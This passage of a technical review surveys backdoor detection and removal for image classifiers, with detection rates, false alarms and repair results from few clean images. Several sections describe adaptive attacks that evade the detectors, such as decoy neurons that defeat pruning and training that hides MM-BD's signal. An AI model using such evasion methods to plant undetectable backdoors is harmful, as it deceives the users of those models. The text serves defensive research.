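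The evaluation used several thousand models, including 2,000 from a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. In a separate comparison with other detectors, the results for patches, blended patterns and image filters were:

| Dataset | Detected, trigger works on all classes | Detected, trigger works on one class | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–100% | 88–100% | 0–4% |
| German traffic signs | 96–100% | 74–100% | 0–4% |
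| 20 ImageNet classes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 97–100% | 97–100% | 0–2% |

These results are strong for a method with so little access, but the defender has to include the right kind of template. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a new type of attack until someone adds it to its list.

Choosing a threshold is also harder than some of the results suggest. For LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image, the paper reports perfect separation of backdoored and backdoor-free models. However, the triggers found in backdoored CIFAR-10 models had an average smoothed ASR of 75% or less, compared with 16% in backdoor-free ones. A threshold of 50% would separate those averages, but the standard 95% would miss a typical backdoored model. A defender with one suspect model and no others for comparison wouldn't know to lower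 the threshold.

### False alarms on backdoor-free models

A false alarm can lead a user to discard a good model or risk its accuracy on an unnecessary repair. Neural Cleanse's threshold can often cause false alarms even if the method's own statistical assumption holds. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out that the method assumes the mask sizes of labels without a backdoor follow a normal distribution. Each such label then has a 2.3% chance of having a mask size more than two standard deviations below the mean. With ten such labels, the chance that at least one mask is that small is about 21%.

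Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on 30 backdoor-free models for each dataset except TinyImageNet, where they used ten. Their comparison includes Neural Cleanse with one clean image per class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (10 images per class on CIFAR-10, otherwise 1) | 43% | 47% | 70% | 33% |
| PT-RED (100 per class on CIFAR-10, otherwise 2) | 23% | 10% | 0% | 33% |
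| MM-BD (no images) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With one clean image per class, Neural Cleanse still detected 93% of the CIFAR-100 models with a BadNets patch. But it also flagged almost half the backdoor-free models, so a flag was weak evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the small clean set, because they also differ in their images and number of classes.

PT-RED's 23% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is surprising because the 2019 study, also with 100 images per class, had found no false alarms in 25 models. The later study used a different network. The earlier result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because a detector that falsely flags 11% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 25.

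A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. Across the CIFAR-10 models, MM-BD detected 91% of backdoors with 11% false alarms at its usual threshold of 0.05, and 82% with no false alarms at 0.005.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor. At its usual threshold, MM-BD would flag about nine of them and about 112 of the 990 clean models, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

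HTell, a newer detector introduced in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), does better on this measure. It doesn't need images either. It feeds random numbers directly into a network's final layers and checks whether one label comes up unusually often. In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 backdoor-free models, it detected 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the backdoor-free ones. In the same illustration, it would flag about ten backdoored models and 21 backdoor-free ones.

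Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. When DeBackdoor chose the wrong target label for a digit model, it usually chose 8, because a large patch can make many other digits look like an 8. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that such alarms are useful, since the flagged labels are easier to attack. That is reasonable if the user wants to know whether a model is safe to use where someone might attack it, but these alarms don't help a user who wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model.

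### Attackers who prepare for the detector

Most of these detection rates were measured on attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector. Even against such attacks, trigger reconstruction has a mixed record. TrojAI, a US government research programme, set teams a series of backdoor-detection tasks, and its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trigger reconstruction as successful in more than half the rounds. According to the report, the method's weaknesses include handling several triggers for one label and triggers that resemble ordinary image content.

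An adaptive attacker can manipulate the quantity that a detector measures. Wang and colleagues did this to MM-BD by training a backdoored model to reduce the target label's maximum lead and increase the leads of the other labels. The model kept an ASR of 96% and a clean accuracy of 89%, and its p-value of 0.34 was far too high to trigger an alarm. The attacker needed full control of training and a lot of computing time. One pass through the data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all of normal training.

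Other attacks need only poisoned data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes one in which the attacker puts the trigger on images from several classes but changes the labels of only some. The network learns to ignore the trigger on the rest, so fewer kinds of image reveal the backdoor. This attack was substantially harder for existing detectors to catch than an ordinary dirty-label one.

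The same paper uses a few clean images per class to make detectors more sensitive. It first estimates which internal features the network normally uses to recognise a class, such as "truck", then penalises the detector's search for relying on them. If "truck" still gets an unusually high score, a trigger is a more likely explanation. With this addition, MM-BD, which was designed to work without clean images, performed significantly better than it did alone.

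Trigger reconstruction can fail when the trigger's shape changes. *GARD* (2026) tested this on CLIP with InverTune, a defence that uses a small patch to identify the target label. When the real trigger was also a patch, InverTune correctly identified the label as "banana". When the trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, the backdoor still had an ASR of 94%, but InverTune picked "screen", so any repair based on its answer would start from the wrong label.

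Attackers can also hide a trigger among the normal features of the source class. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), an imprecise search for the trigger then tends to recover those features instead. The paper's more precise method had 96% to 99% detection accuracy on six combinations of attack and dataset. But *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes other backdoors designed to evade trigger reconstruction, and *BadBone* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse failed to stop its attack in a test on six CIFAR-10 models. High detection rates against familiar attacks may therefore not hold against an attack designed to break the detector's assumption.

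## Removal experiments that retrain the model on few images

The owner of a suspect model can try to repair it whether or not a detector has flagged it. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the whole network on the clean set.

### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 on small networks with six kinds of backdoor, using a clean set of 5% of the training data. The table also shows results for their own method, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD).

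| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 17.2% | 4.8% |
| Patch optimised against the network (Trojan) | 100% | 71.8% | 19.6% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 36.6% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 75.1% | 9.2% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 99.9% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Reflection, on traffic signs | 95.2% | 14.4% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.0% to 37.4% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%. It nearly removed some backdoors, but others still worked on three out of four images.

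The training rule explains why a backdoor can survive. Suppose neuron j in the last hidden layer responds to the white square and passes its output h_j to the score for class k through the weight W_kj. Gradient descent changes this weight in proportion to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_k(x_i)-\mathbb 1[y_i=k]\big)\,h_j(x_i)$$

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k and the indicator equals 1 if k is the correct label. Both factors are close to zero. The first measures the network's error, and a backdoored network already classifies nearly all clean images correctly. The second is the neuron's response, and clean images contain no square. The weights that make the trigger work therefore hardly change.

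Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does affect them, but slowly. With the settings Li and colleagues used for NAD, it would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 1% over the whole run.

Real networks separate the two jobs less neatly. If the same neurons respond to triggers and to ordinary shapes, retraining on clean images will change them too. Li and colleagues suspect that their small network mixed the two jobs heavily. They also suggest that random changes to the training images helped by accident, because shifting a picture leaves a black edge that may resemble the black-and-white BadNets patch. The shifted picture keeps its correct label, so the network learns to ignore something like the trigger.

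A higher learning rate or longer training changes the weights more but causes overfitting, and the clean set is too small to restore what the network loses. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, and it reached only 61% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the backdoored network. Most later repair methods add a loss term that acts directly on the backdoor, so training doesn't have to rely on large, undirected weight changes.

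### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

NAD first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, called the teacher, on the clean set. The original network, called the student, then trains on the same images while learning to match where the teacher's neurons respond.

To make the comparison, NAD squares the outputs of all the channels in a layer and adds them up at each position in the image. The result is an attention map, which is high wherever the layer responds strongly. If A^T and A^S are the teacher's and student's maps at layer l, each scaled to length 1, the student minimises

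$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\sum_l\big\lVert A^T_l(x_i)-A^S_l(x_i)\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term keeps the labels correct, and β sets the strength of the imitation.

The average ASR fell to 7.2%, far lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, although the teacher was only a fine-tuned network. Li and colleagues argue that the maps combine all channels, so backdoor neurons receive a gradient even when clean images don't activate them. This can be only partly right, because with squared outputs the gradient for a channel is proportional to that channel's own output, so a channel that stays at zero on every clean image gets no gradient. The argument works better for channels that respond weakly to clean images.

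After about 20 passes through the data, the student began to copy what remained of the teacher's backdoor, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping after a few passes.

They set β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. They advise raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. With β at 50,000, the network lost more than 50 points.

NAD became a standard comparison for later methods, partly because others found it less effective. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, said that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate (ASR) and lowered accuracy. Their version also makes the student copy how different attention maps relate to one another, and they report an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's.

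### Training against the worst shared pattern

I-BAU, the method introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, also from 2021, creates a substitute for the missing trigger. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find one pattern δ, of strength at most C, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network still gives the correct labels. Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate pattern for each image, but I-BAU uses a shared one because a trigger has to work on many images. I-BAU doesn't require a guess at the target label, so it can also handle backdoors with many targets.

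The obvious algorithm alternates between the two problems, but its ASR varied widely over 20 runs. One reason is that it treats δ as fixed while it changes the weights, when in fact the most damaging pattern changes with them. Writing H for the loss above, I-BAU uses the full gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The second term estimates how a change in the weights will shift the pattern, and how that shift will affect the loss.

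The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 5,000 clean images. Against seven single-target attacks, I-BAU reduced the ASR from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3% and lost 1.3 to 2.5 points of accuracy. The paper reports each result at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had fallen to about that of the best competing method, a stopping point that an ordinary defender wouldn't have.

The paper also proves upper bounds on how often a repaired model will misclassify new images containing a pattern of limited strength. The bounds for linear classifiers and for neural networks share the term

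$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

where ξ is the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence, this term is 0.05 for 5,000 images, 0.37 for 100 and 1.16 for ten. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with ten images the theorem guarantees nothing. That doesn't prove that repair must fail, but any success would need another explanation.

### Flat minima and shifted features

Two methods from 2023 change the network's weights or features instead of looking for a pattern in the image. FT-SAM fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation, which solves

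$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low even after a small, harmful change ε to the weights. Disturbing the weights can activate neurons that clean images normally leave silent, so training may then change them.

Feature shift tuning, or FST, moves the final layer away from its original weights. If w₀ holds those weights and w the new ones, it minimises

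$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta,w}(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,w_0\rangle\qquad\text{with }\lVert w\rVert=\lVert w_0\rVert$$

The second term is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones. As the final layer's weights move away from that direction, the earlier layers have to produce different features to keep the labels correct, which can break the link between trigger and target.

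*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* compared both methods on six attacks, with a 5% clean set and a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives average ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and network | No repair | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7% (93.7%) | 2.0% (92.9%) | 39.9% (93.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5% (92.2%) | 6.5% (90.3%) | 21.5% (91.6%) |
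| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 99.0% (94.2%) | 34.1% (94.6%) | 35.5% (89.7%) |

FT-SAM did very well on CIFAR-10 but left the patch backdoor intact on traffic signs, with an ASR of 100%. FST left it intact on both datasets with ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, FT-SAM brought the ASR of five attacks below 0.4% but lowered accuracy by about seven to nine points. The comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method and uses benchmark settings for FT-SAM, so better tuning might improve its results on traffic signs. A defender couldn't easily do that tuning, though, because accuracy on traffic signs was as high as before and couldn't be used to detect the remaining backdoor.

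### Training one added layer

All of these methods adjust the entire network, whose millions of weights can overfit a small clean set. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) freezes the suspect network and trains a single new layer inside it. The layer linearly mixes the channels at one point in the network and outputs the same number of channels. It initially leaves them unchanged, and is then trained to filter out the trigger's contribution and let the rest through.

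For each clean image, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Take the wrong label that currently has the highest score, as a guess at the target.
2. Find a small change to the image that pushes it towards that label, as a stand-in for the trigger.
3. Adjust the new layer so that the changed image gets its correct label again and the original image keeps its own.

One term in the loss is −log(1 − s′), where s′ is the probability the model assigns to the guessed target on the changed image. This term grows rapidly as s′ approaches 1. The other terms reward correct labels on both versions of the image.

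The choice of stand-in affects how well the backdoor is removed. When Zhu and colleagues used one shared pattern with no target label, as I-BAU does, the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger remained at 75%. The ASR fell to 0.2% when they used targeted changes for each image.

With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks from 95.2% to 1.6%, while accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. Accuracy fell more on TinyImageNet, from 56.5% to 50.5%. The method also worked against four attacks that used adversarial training to prepare the backdoored model, reducing their ASR to between 3.9% and 5.2%.

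Late layers in a ResNet-18 have 512 channels, so the new layer has about 262,000 mixing weights, compared with roughly 11 million in the full network. With 50 clean images, that is still more than 5,000 weights per image. Starting from a layer that changes nothing probably helps as much as having fewer weights, because a short training run cannot move far from the original network.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

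The method proposed in the November 2025 paper that compared FT-SAM and FST estimates the combined effect of trigger-activated changes on the features, the numbers that reach the final layer, instead of searching for an image pattern. A trigger-activated change is the difference between a neuron's output on a triggered image and on the original, which a defender cannot measure without the trigger.

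Let z_i be the features of clean image i and w_k the final layer's weights for class k. For each class, the method finds the shortest vector s_k that would move every clean image into that class when added to its features. Leaving out the final layer's constant terms, as the paper does, the problem is

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(z_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } j\ne k$$

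This optimization problem has a single best solution that standard software can find exactly, a guarantee that trigger reconstruction in the image lacks. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small result points to the target label. Fine-tuning then trains the network to give the correct label to both z_i and z_i + s_k, with β setting the weight on the second task.

With a 5% clean set, the average attack success rate after repair was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on traffic signs and 0.4% on TinyImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points respectively.

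The method depends on having one target label, and the threshold for "unusually small" varied by dataset. For TinyImageNet it was −3.5 standard deviations instead of −2, because even a backdoor-free model had a class at −2.45. When the method picked a class at random at each training step instead of identifying the target, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.7%, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

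### Repair with low-rank adapters

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) trains far fewer weights still. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 512-by-512 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together have 8,192 entries, while W has 262,144. The whole repair changes between 8,000 and 16,000 parameters.

The method first uses the adapter as a detector. For each class, it trains an adapter towards that class and measures how large the change BA is relative to W and how closely BA points in the same direction as W. Arazzi and Nocera reason that a network with a shortcut to "truck" should need only a small change, in a direction its weights already support. They run the test once with clean images and once with images generated from the model. The method repairs a class if the two runs agree on it, and considers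 a wider set if they disagree.

The top-ranked class was the true target in 86.7% of tests at a 20% poisoning rate. The two runs agreed on a class for about 70% of a group of backdoored models, and that class was correct 98% of the time. Weaker poisoning was much harder to find, and at a rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, even the wider set contained the target only 42% of the time.

To repair the model, the method reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class. If the trigger is compact, the method pastes it onto correctly labelled clean images and trains the adapter on them. If the trigger spreads over the whole image, the method briefly fine-tunes on clean images instead.

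Arazzi and Nocera gave every method a 5% clean set and averaged the results over datasets ranging from handwritten digits to CIFAR-100:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Mean ASR | Median ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA repair | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

The LoRA repair kept far more accuracy but failed badly on some models. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with a warping backdoor, the attack success rate fell only from 98% to 92%. The comparison also uses different sets of models for different methods, since NAD and I-BAU ran on only two of the four network types, and the LoRA averages include only models whose target the detector had correctly identified.

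A more serious problem is that the experiment used the real trigger to choose the final model. It saved several versions during training and kept the one with the lowest ASR among those within five points of the original accuracy. When the detector named several possible targets, the method repaired each in turn and kept the version in which the attack stopped working. The results therefore describe the best version available, and a defender, who would have to choose without the trigger, could end up with a worse one.

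The tests on backdoor-free models need no trigger and are more directly useful. The detector raised a false alarm on 12 of 48 such models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at most. NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of backdoor-free CIFAR-10 models by 20 to 31 points on average.

### What happens with fewer images

Several papers repeated their experiments with smaller clean sets. The table gives averages where a paper tested more than one attack. All rows for I-BAU and the neural polarizer are for CIFAR-10.

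| Method and test | Clean images | Per class | ASR after repair | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, six attacks | 5% of training set | – | 7.2% | 2.7 points |
| | 1% of training set | – | 35.9% | 4.7 |
| I-BAU, original paper, one attack | 2,500 | 250 | 7.0% | 2.7 |
| | 500 | 50 | 5.2% | 4.9 |
| | 100 | 10 | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| I-BAU, tested by Zhu and colleagues, three attacks | 500 | 50 | 14.9% | 14.7 |
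| | 250 | 25 | 51.1% | 21.6 |
| Neural polarizer, same three attacks | 500 | 50 | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| | 250 | 25 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| | 50 | 5 | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Reconstructed changes, CIFAR-10, six attacks | 2,500 | 250 | 2.4% | 1.5 |
| | 500 | 50 | 1.0% | 3.1 |
| Reconstructed changes, traffic signs, six attacks | about 1,960 | about 46 | 2.4% | 0.3 |
| | about 390 | about 9 | 0.0% | 24.1 |
| Reconstructed changes, TinyImageNet, six attacks | 5,000 | 25 | 0.4% | 3.3 |
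| | 1,000 | 5 | 0.0% | 5.4 |

The 2025 paper describes its smallest clean set only as 1% of the training data. This is about nine images per class for traffic signs and about five for TinyImageNet, so both results are recent few-shot tests. The accuracy loss differed greatly between the two datasets. The paper attributes the 24-point loss on traffic signs to that dataset's complexity. Another possible cause is β, which was 20 times higher for traffic signs than for TinyImageNet, since the paper's own tests show that raising β lowers accuracy.

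Clean accuracy fell in every row of the table as the clean set shrank. Outside the table, the 2025 method was an exception, losing 7.1 points with 10,000 TinyImageNet images, more than with 1,000. ASR rose sharply for NAD and slowly for the neural polarizer as the clean set shrank, but it fell for I-BAU in its original paper and for the method that reconstructs trigger-activated changes.

A lower ASR with fewer images is odd, because fewer images cannot reveal more about the trigger. Retraining probably damaged the network as a whole, which may also have weakened its response to the trigger. The I-BAU paper reports an extreme case, in which NAD with 100 images left an ASR of only 5.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 36.1%.

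Published results for the same method also vary. Against a blended pattern on CIFAR-10, NAD left an ASR of 4.0% in the tests by Li and colleagues, 13.0% in the I-BAU paper and 47.6% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Accuracy fell least in Zhu and colleagues' tests, by 1.4 points, which suggests that NAD changed the network less there. The networks and poisoning rates differed, and only Li and colleagues tuned β for each attack.

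The I-BAU paper found that NAD's accuracy on traffic signs fell to between 10% and 48%. It attributes the drop to random flipping of the training images, which can turn one sign into another. However, Li and colleagues also list flipping among their settings and lost less than two points of accuracy on the same dataset, so flipping may not fully explain the drop.

The conflicting results for I-BAU matter most to defenders with few images. Its original paper reports that it still worked with 100 images, but Zhu and colleagues found that one attack still had an ASR of 99.4% when I-BAU was given 250. The original paper tested smaller clean sets against only one attack, a watermark-like trigger, which was the attack I-BAU had removed most completely with 5,000 images. I-BAU might have done worse against the other attacks. The two papers also used different networks. In later tests with 10 to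 200 images, I-BAU was unreliable.

The neural polarizer therefore has the best evidence here for repair with about five images per class, though that evidence comes from its inventors' paper and covers three attacks on one dataset. Even in that setting, a defender would struggle to confirm the result. An accuracy of 90% measured on fifty images has a standard error of about four points, roughly equal to the accuracy lost in the repair. The defender would also need additional clean images to check the repaired model, because images used for training are no longer a fair test.

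## Removal experiments that prune or mask the network

If only a few neurons respond to the trigger, a defender could prune (delete) them and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model gave early support for this idea, since three groups of its neurons became active only when the trigger was present. Masking is a gentler version of pruning that multiplies weights or the outputs of neurons by numbers between 0 and 1. With both methods, the defender has to find the right neurons or weights without knowing the trigger.

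### Deleting quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that neurons that detect the trigger should have low output on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average output, until accuracy on clean images falls too far.

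As the defender prunes a layer, the first deletions change nothing because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next deletions remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Further pruning removes neurons that the network needs to classify clean images. On a face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger, pruning lowered the ASR from 99% to 0% and reduced accuracy by about four points. Across the networks tested, the backdoor stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were pruned.

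Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats this defence. The attacker trains a normal network, deletes its quiet neurons and plants the backdoor in the ones that remain, then puts the deleted neurons back with settings that keep them quiet. The defender deletes these decoys first. On the face network, the ASR dropped only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Fine-Pruning therefore adds a second step, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean images. In the attack with decoys, the trigger and ordinary images activate the same neurons, so this fine-tuning can change the weights that make the trigger work.

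| Network and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor in the face experiments, so those results don't show that pruning helps. The traffic-sign results do show this, although the attack there had no target label and any wrong answer counted as a success. The user in these experiments had supplied the training data and outsourced the training, so clean images were plentiful.

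### Why quietness is a poor guide with ten images

Many useful neurons respond to features that are absent from most pictures, such as a ship's mast. If a neuron responds to 5% of ordinary images, the chance that it is inactive on all of n randomly chosen images is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten images and practically zero for 500. With ten images, a defender would therefore find many inactive neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

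In *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023) tested pruning based only on how inactive neurons were, using ten CIFAR-10 images and no fine-tuning afterwards. The attack success rate stayed at 100% for a patch and 99.9% for a blended pattern, and fell to 75% and 56% for two other attacks. (The paper prints an average of 48%, but the four figures average 83%.) Clean accuracy was still about 92%, so the pruning did little harm, but it mostly failed to remove the backdoor.

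The rule for when to stop pruning also becomes unreliable, because ten images give only a rough measure of accuracy. Fine-tuning on the same ten images must then repair any damage from pruning.

### Disturbing the neurons

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for neurons that are easy to activate. A typical neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose that on a clean picture, a trigger neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If the defender increases the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, the total becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the neuron activates without any trigger.

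When Wu and Wang perturbed all the neurons to cause as many errors as possible, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a backdoor-free one. Most of the misclassified images received the target label, so a defender can partly activate the backdoor with clean images.

ANP gives each neuron a mask value mₖ, which starts at 1 and multiplies the neuron's weights. It solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\ b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

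where 𝓛 is the average loss on the clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies everything belonging to a neuron by that neuron's number. The inner problem finds the disturbances δ and ξ, limited to size ε, that cause the most errors. The outer problem adjusts the masks so that the network is accurate both with and without the disturbance. Lowering the mask of a sensitive neuron limits the damage it can do. After 2,000 steps, ANP deletes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength.

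A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to mask, compared with about 11 million weights, which leaves less room for overfitting. Wu and Wang tested six attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages:

| Clean images | ASR, Fine-Pruning | ASR, ANP | Clean accuracy, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 93.5% |
| 500 | 21.3% | 1.2% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 34.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% |

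With 50 images, Fine-Pruning lowered the attack success rate of two clean-label attacks to about 1% or less, but left that of the blended pattern at nearly 100%. ANP removed the backdoors even with five images per class, but accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

ANP also has to disturb the neurons by the right amount. Against the blended pattern with 500 images, a limit of ε = 0.1 and one search step left an ASR of 65%. Raising the limit to 0.4 reduced the ASR to 0.5%, but using ten search steps with that limit raised it to 31%, because too many harmless neurons had become sensitive. Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings by testing them on a known attack. This is sensible if the defender can train a backdoored network, which is not possible with only ten images.

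### One image per class with Adversarial Weight Masking

Chai and Chen found that ANP struggles with ten images because the disturbed network no longer favours the target label. ANP also struggles with small networks, where deleting one neuron can cut off a whole channel that ordinary images need. Their method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), differs from ANP by masking individual weights instead of whole neurons and by looking for a harmful pattern in the image instead of a disturbance inside the network.

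AWM solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(x;\ m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}\mathcal L(x+\Delta;\ m\odot\theta)+\gamma\lVert m\rVert_1\Big]$$

where θ contains all d weights, m has one mask value for each, and 𝓛 is again the average loss on the clean images x. The pattern Δ is the same for every image, and τ limits the sum of its pixel changes. The last term penalises large masks, which pushes more weights towards zero. The method works as follows:

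1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Start with an empty pattern and change it over several steps to *increase* the loss. Shrink the pattern if it exceeds the limit τ.
3. Keep the pattern fixed and change the masks over several steps to *decrease* the whole expression in brackets. Keep every mask value between 0 and 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with a new empty pattern, because the most harmful pattern changes as the masks do.

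The paper's pseudocode has the opposite sign in both updates. Running it as written would search for a harmless pattern and then make the network worse, so the signs are presumably a printing error.

I-BAU also trains against a shared image pattern, but it can change the weights in any direction, whereas AWM can only shrink them. This restriction may matter more than the number of adjustable values, since AWM has about 11 million masks on a ResNet-18 and by that count would seem even more likely than ANP to overfit ten pictures.

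Chai and Chen compared the three methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 87.8% and the attack success rate was 97.9%.

| Clean images | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.6% / 10.2% | 86.4% / 11.3% | 86.9% / 10.5% |
| 500 | 83.4% / 11.2% | 84.9% / 35.6% | 83.6% / 12.1% |
| 200 | 83.5% / 11.5% | 82.4% / 83.9% | 84.3% / 10.9% |
| 100 | 81.5% / 11.4% | 78.8% / 97.8% | 83.6% / 11.1% |
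| 50 | 81.1% / 11.2% | 73.8% / 98.9% | 80.5% / 11.4% |
| 10 (one per class) | 60.4% / 32.8% | 60.2% / 97.3% | 76.5% / 9.0% |

These figures include the target class, and the paper counts a defence as successful if the ASR is below 15%. By that standard, all three methods work with 5,000 images. I-BAU fails with 500 images or fewer, while ANP fails only when the defender has ten. AWM still removes the backdoor with one image per class, but it loses 11 points of accuracy.

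Across five attacks in the one-shot setting, AWM left an average ASR of 9.8%, while average accuracy fell from 88.2% to 75.1%. It was less reliable in some tests with more images. Against an optimised, hard-to-see trigger, it left an ASR of 25.7% with 50 images but 10.2% with ten. Chance or a difference in the training settings probably explains the gap. On a small VGG network, the same attack still had an ASR of 45.4% after AWM used 50 images.

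The task was easier on German traffic signs, where one image per class gives 43 images. AWM kept 96.9% accuracy on a ResNet-18 and lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch to 3.7%. ANP did equally well against that patch but left an ASR of 46.5% for a watermark-like trigger, which AWM reduced to 6.7%. Under the paper's rule, a defence succeeds if the ASR is below 1.5/c, where c is the number of classes, so the threshold here is 3.5%. However, the classes differ in size, so even a network without a backdoor could exceed that threshold if the target sign is common.

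Chai and Chen then added AWM's components to ANP one at a time. The table averages their results for five attacks on a ResNet-18 with ten images:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| Masks on individual weights | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| Image pattern added | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on mask size added (full AWM) | 75.1% | 9.8% |

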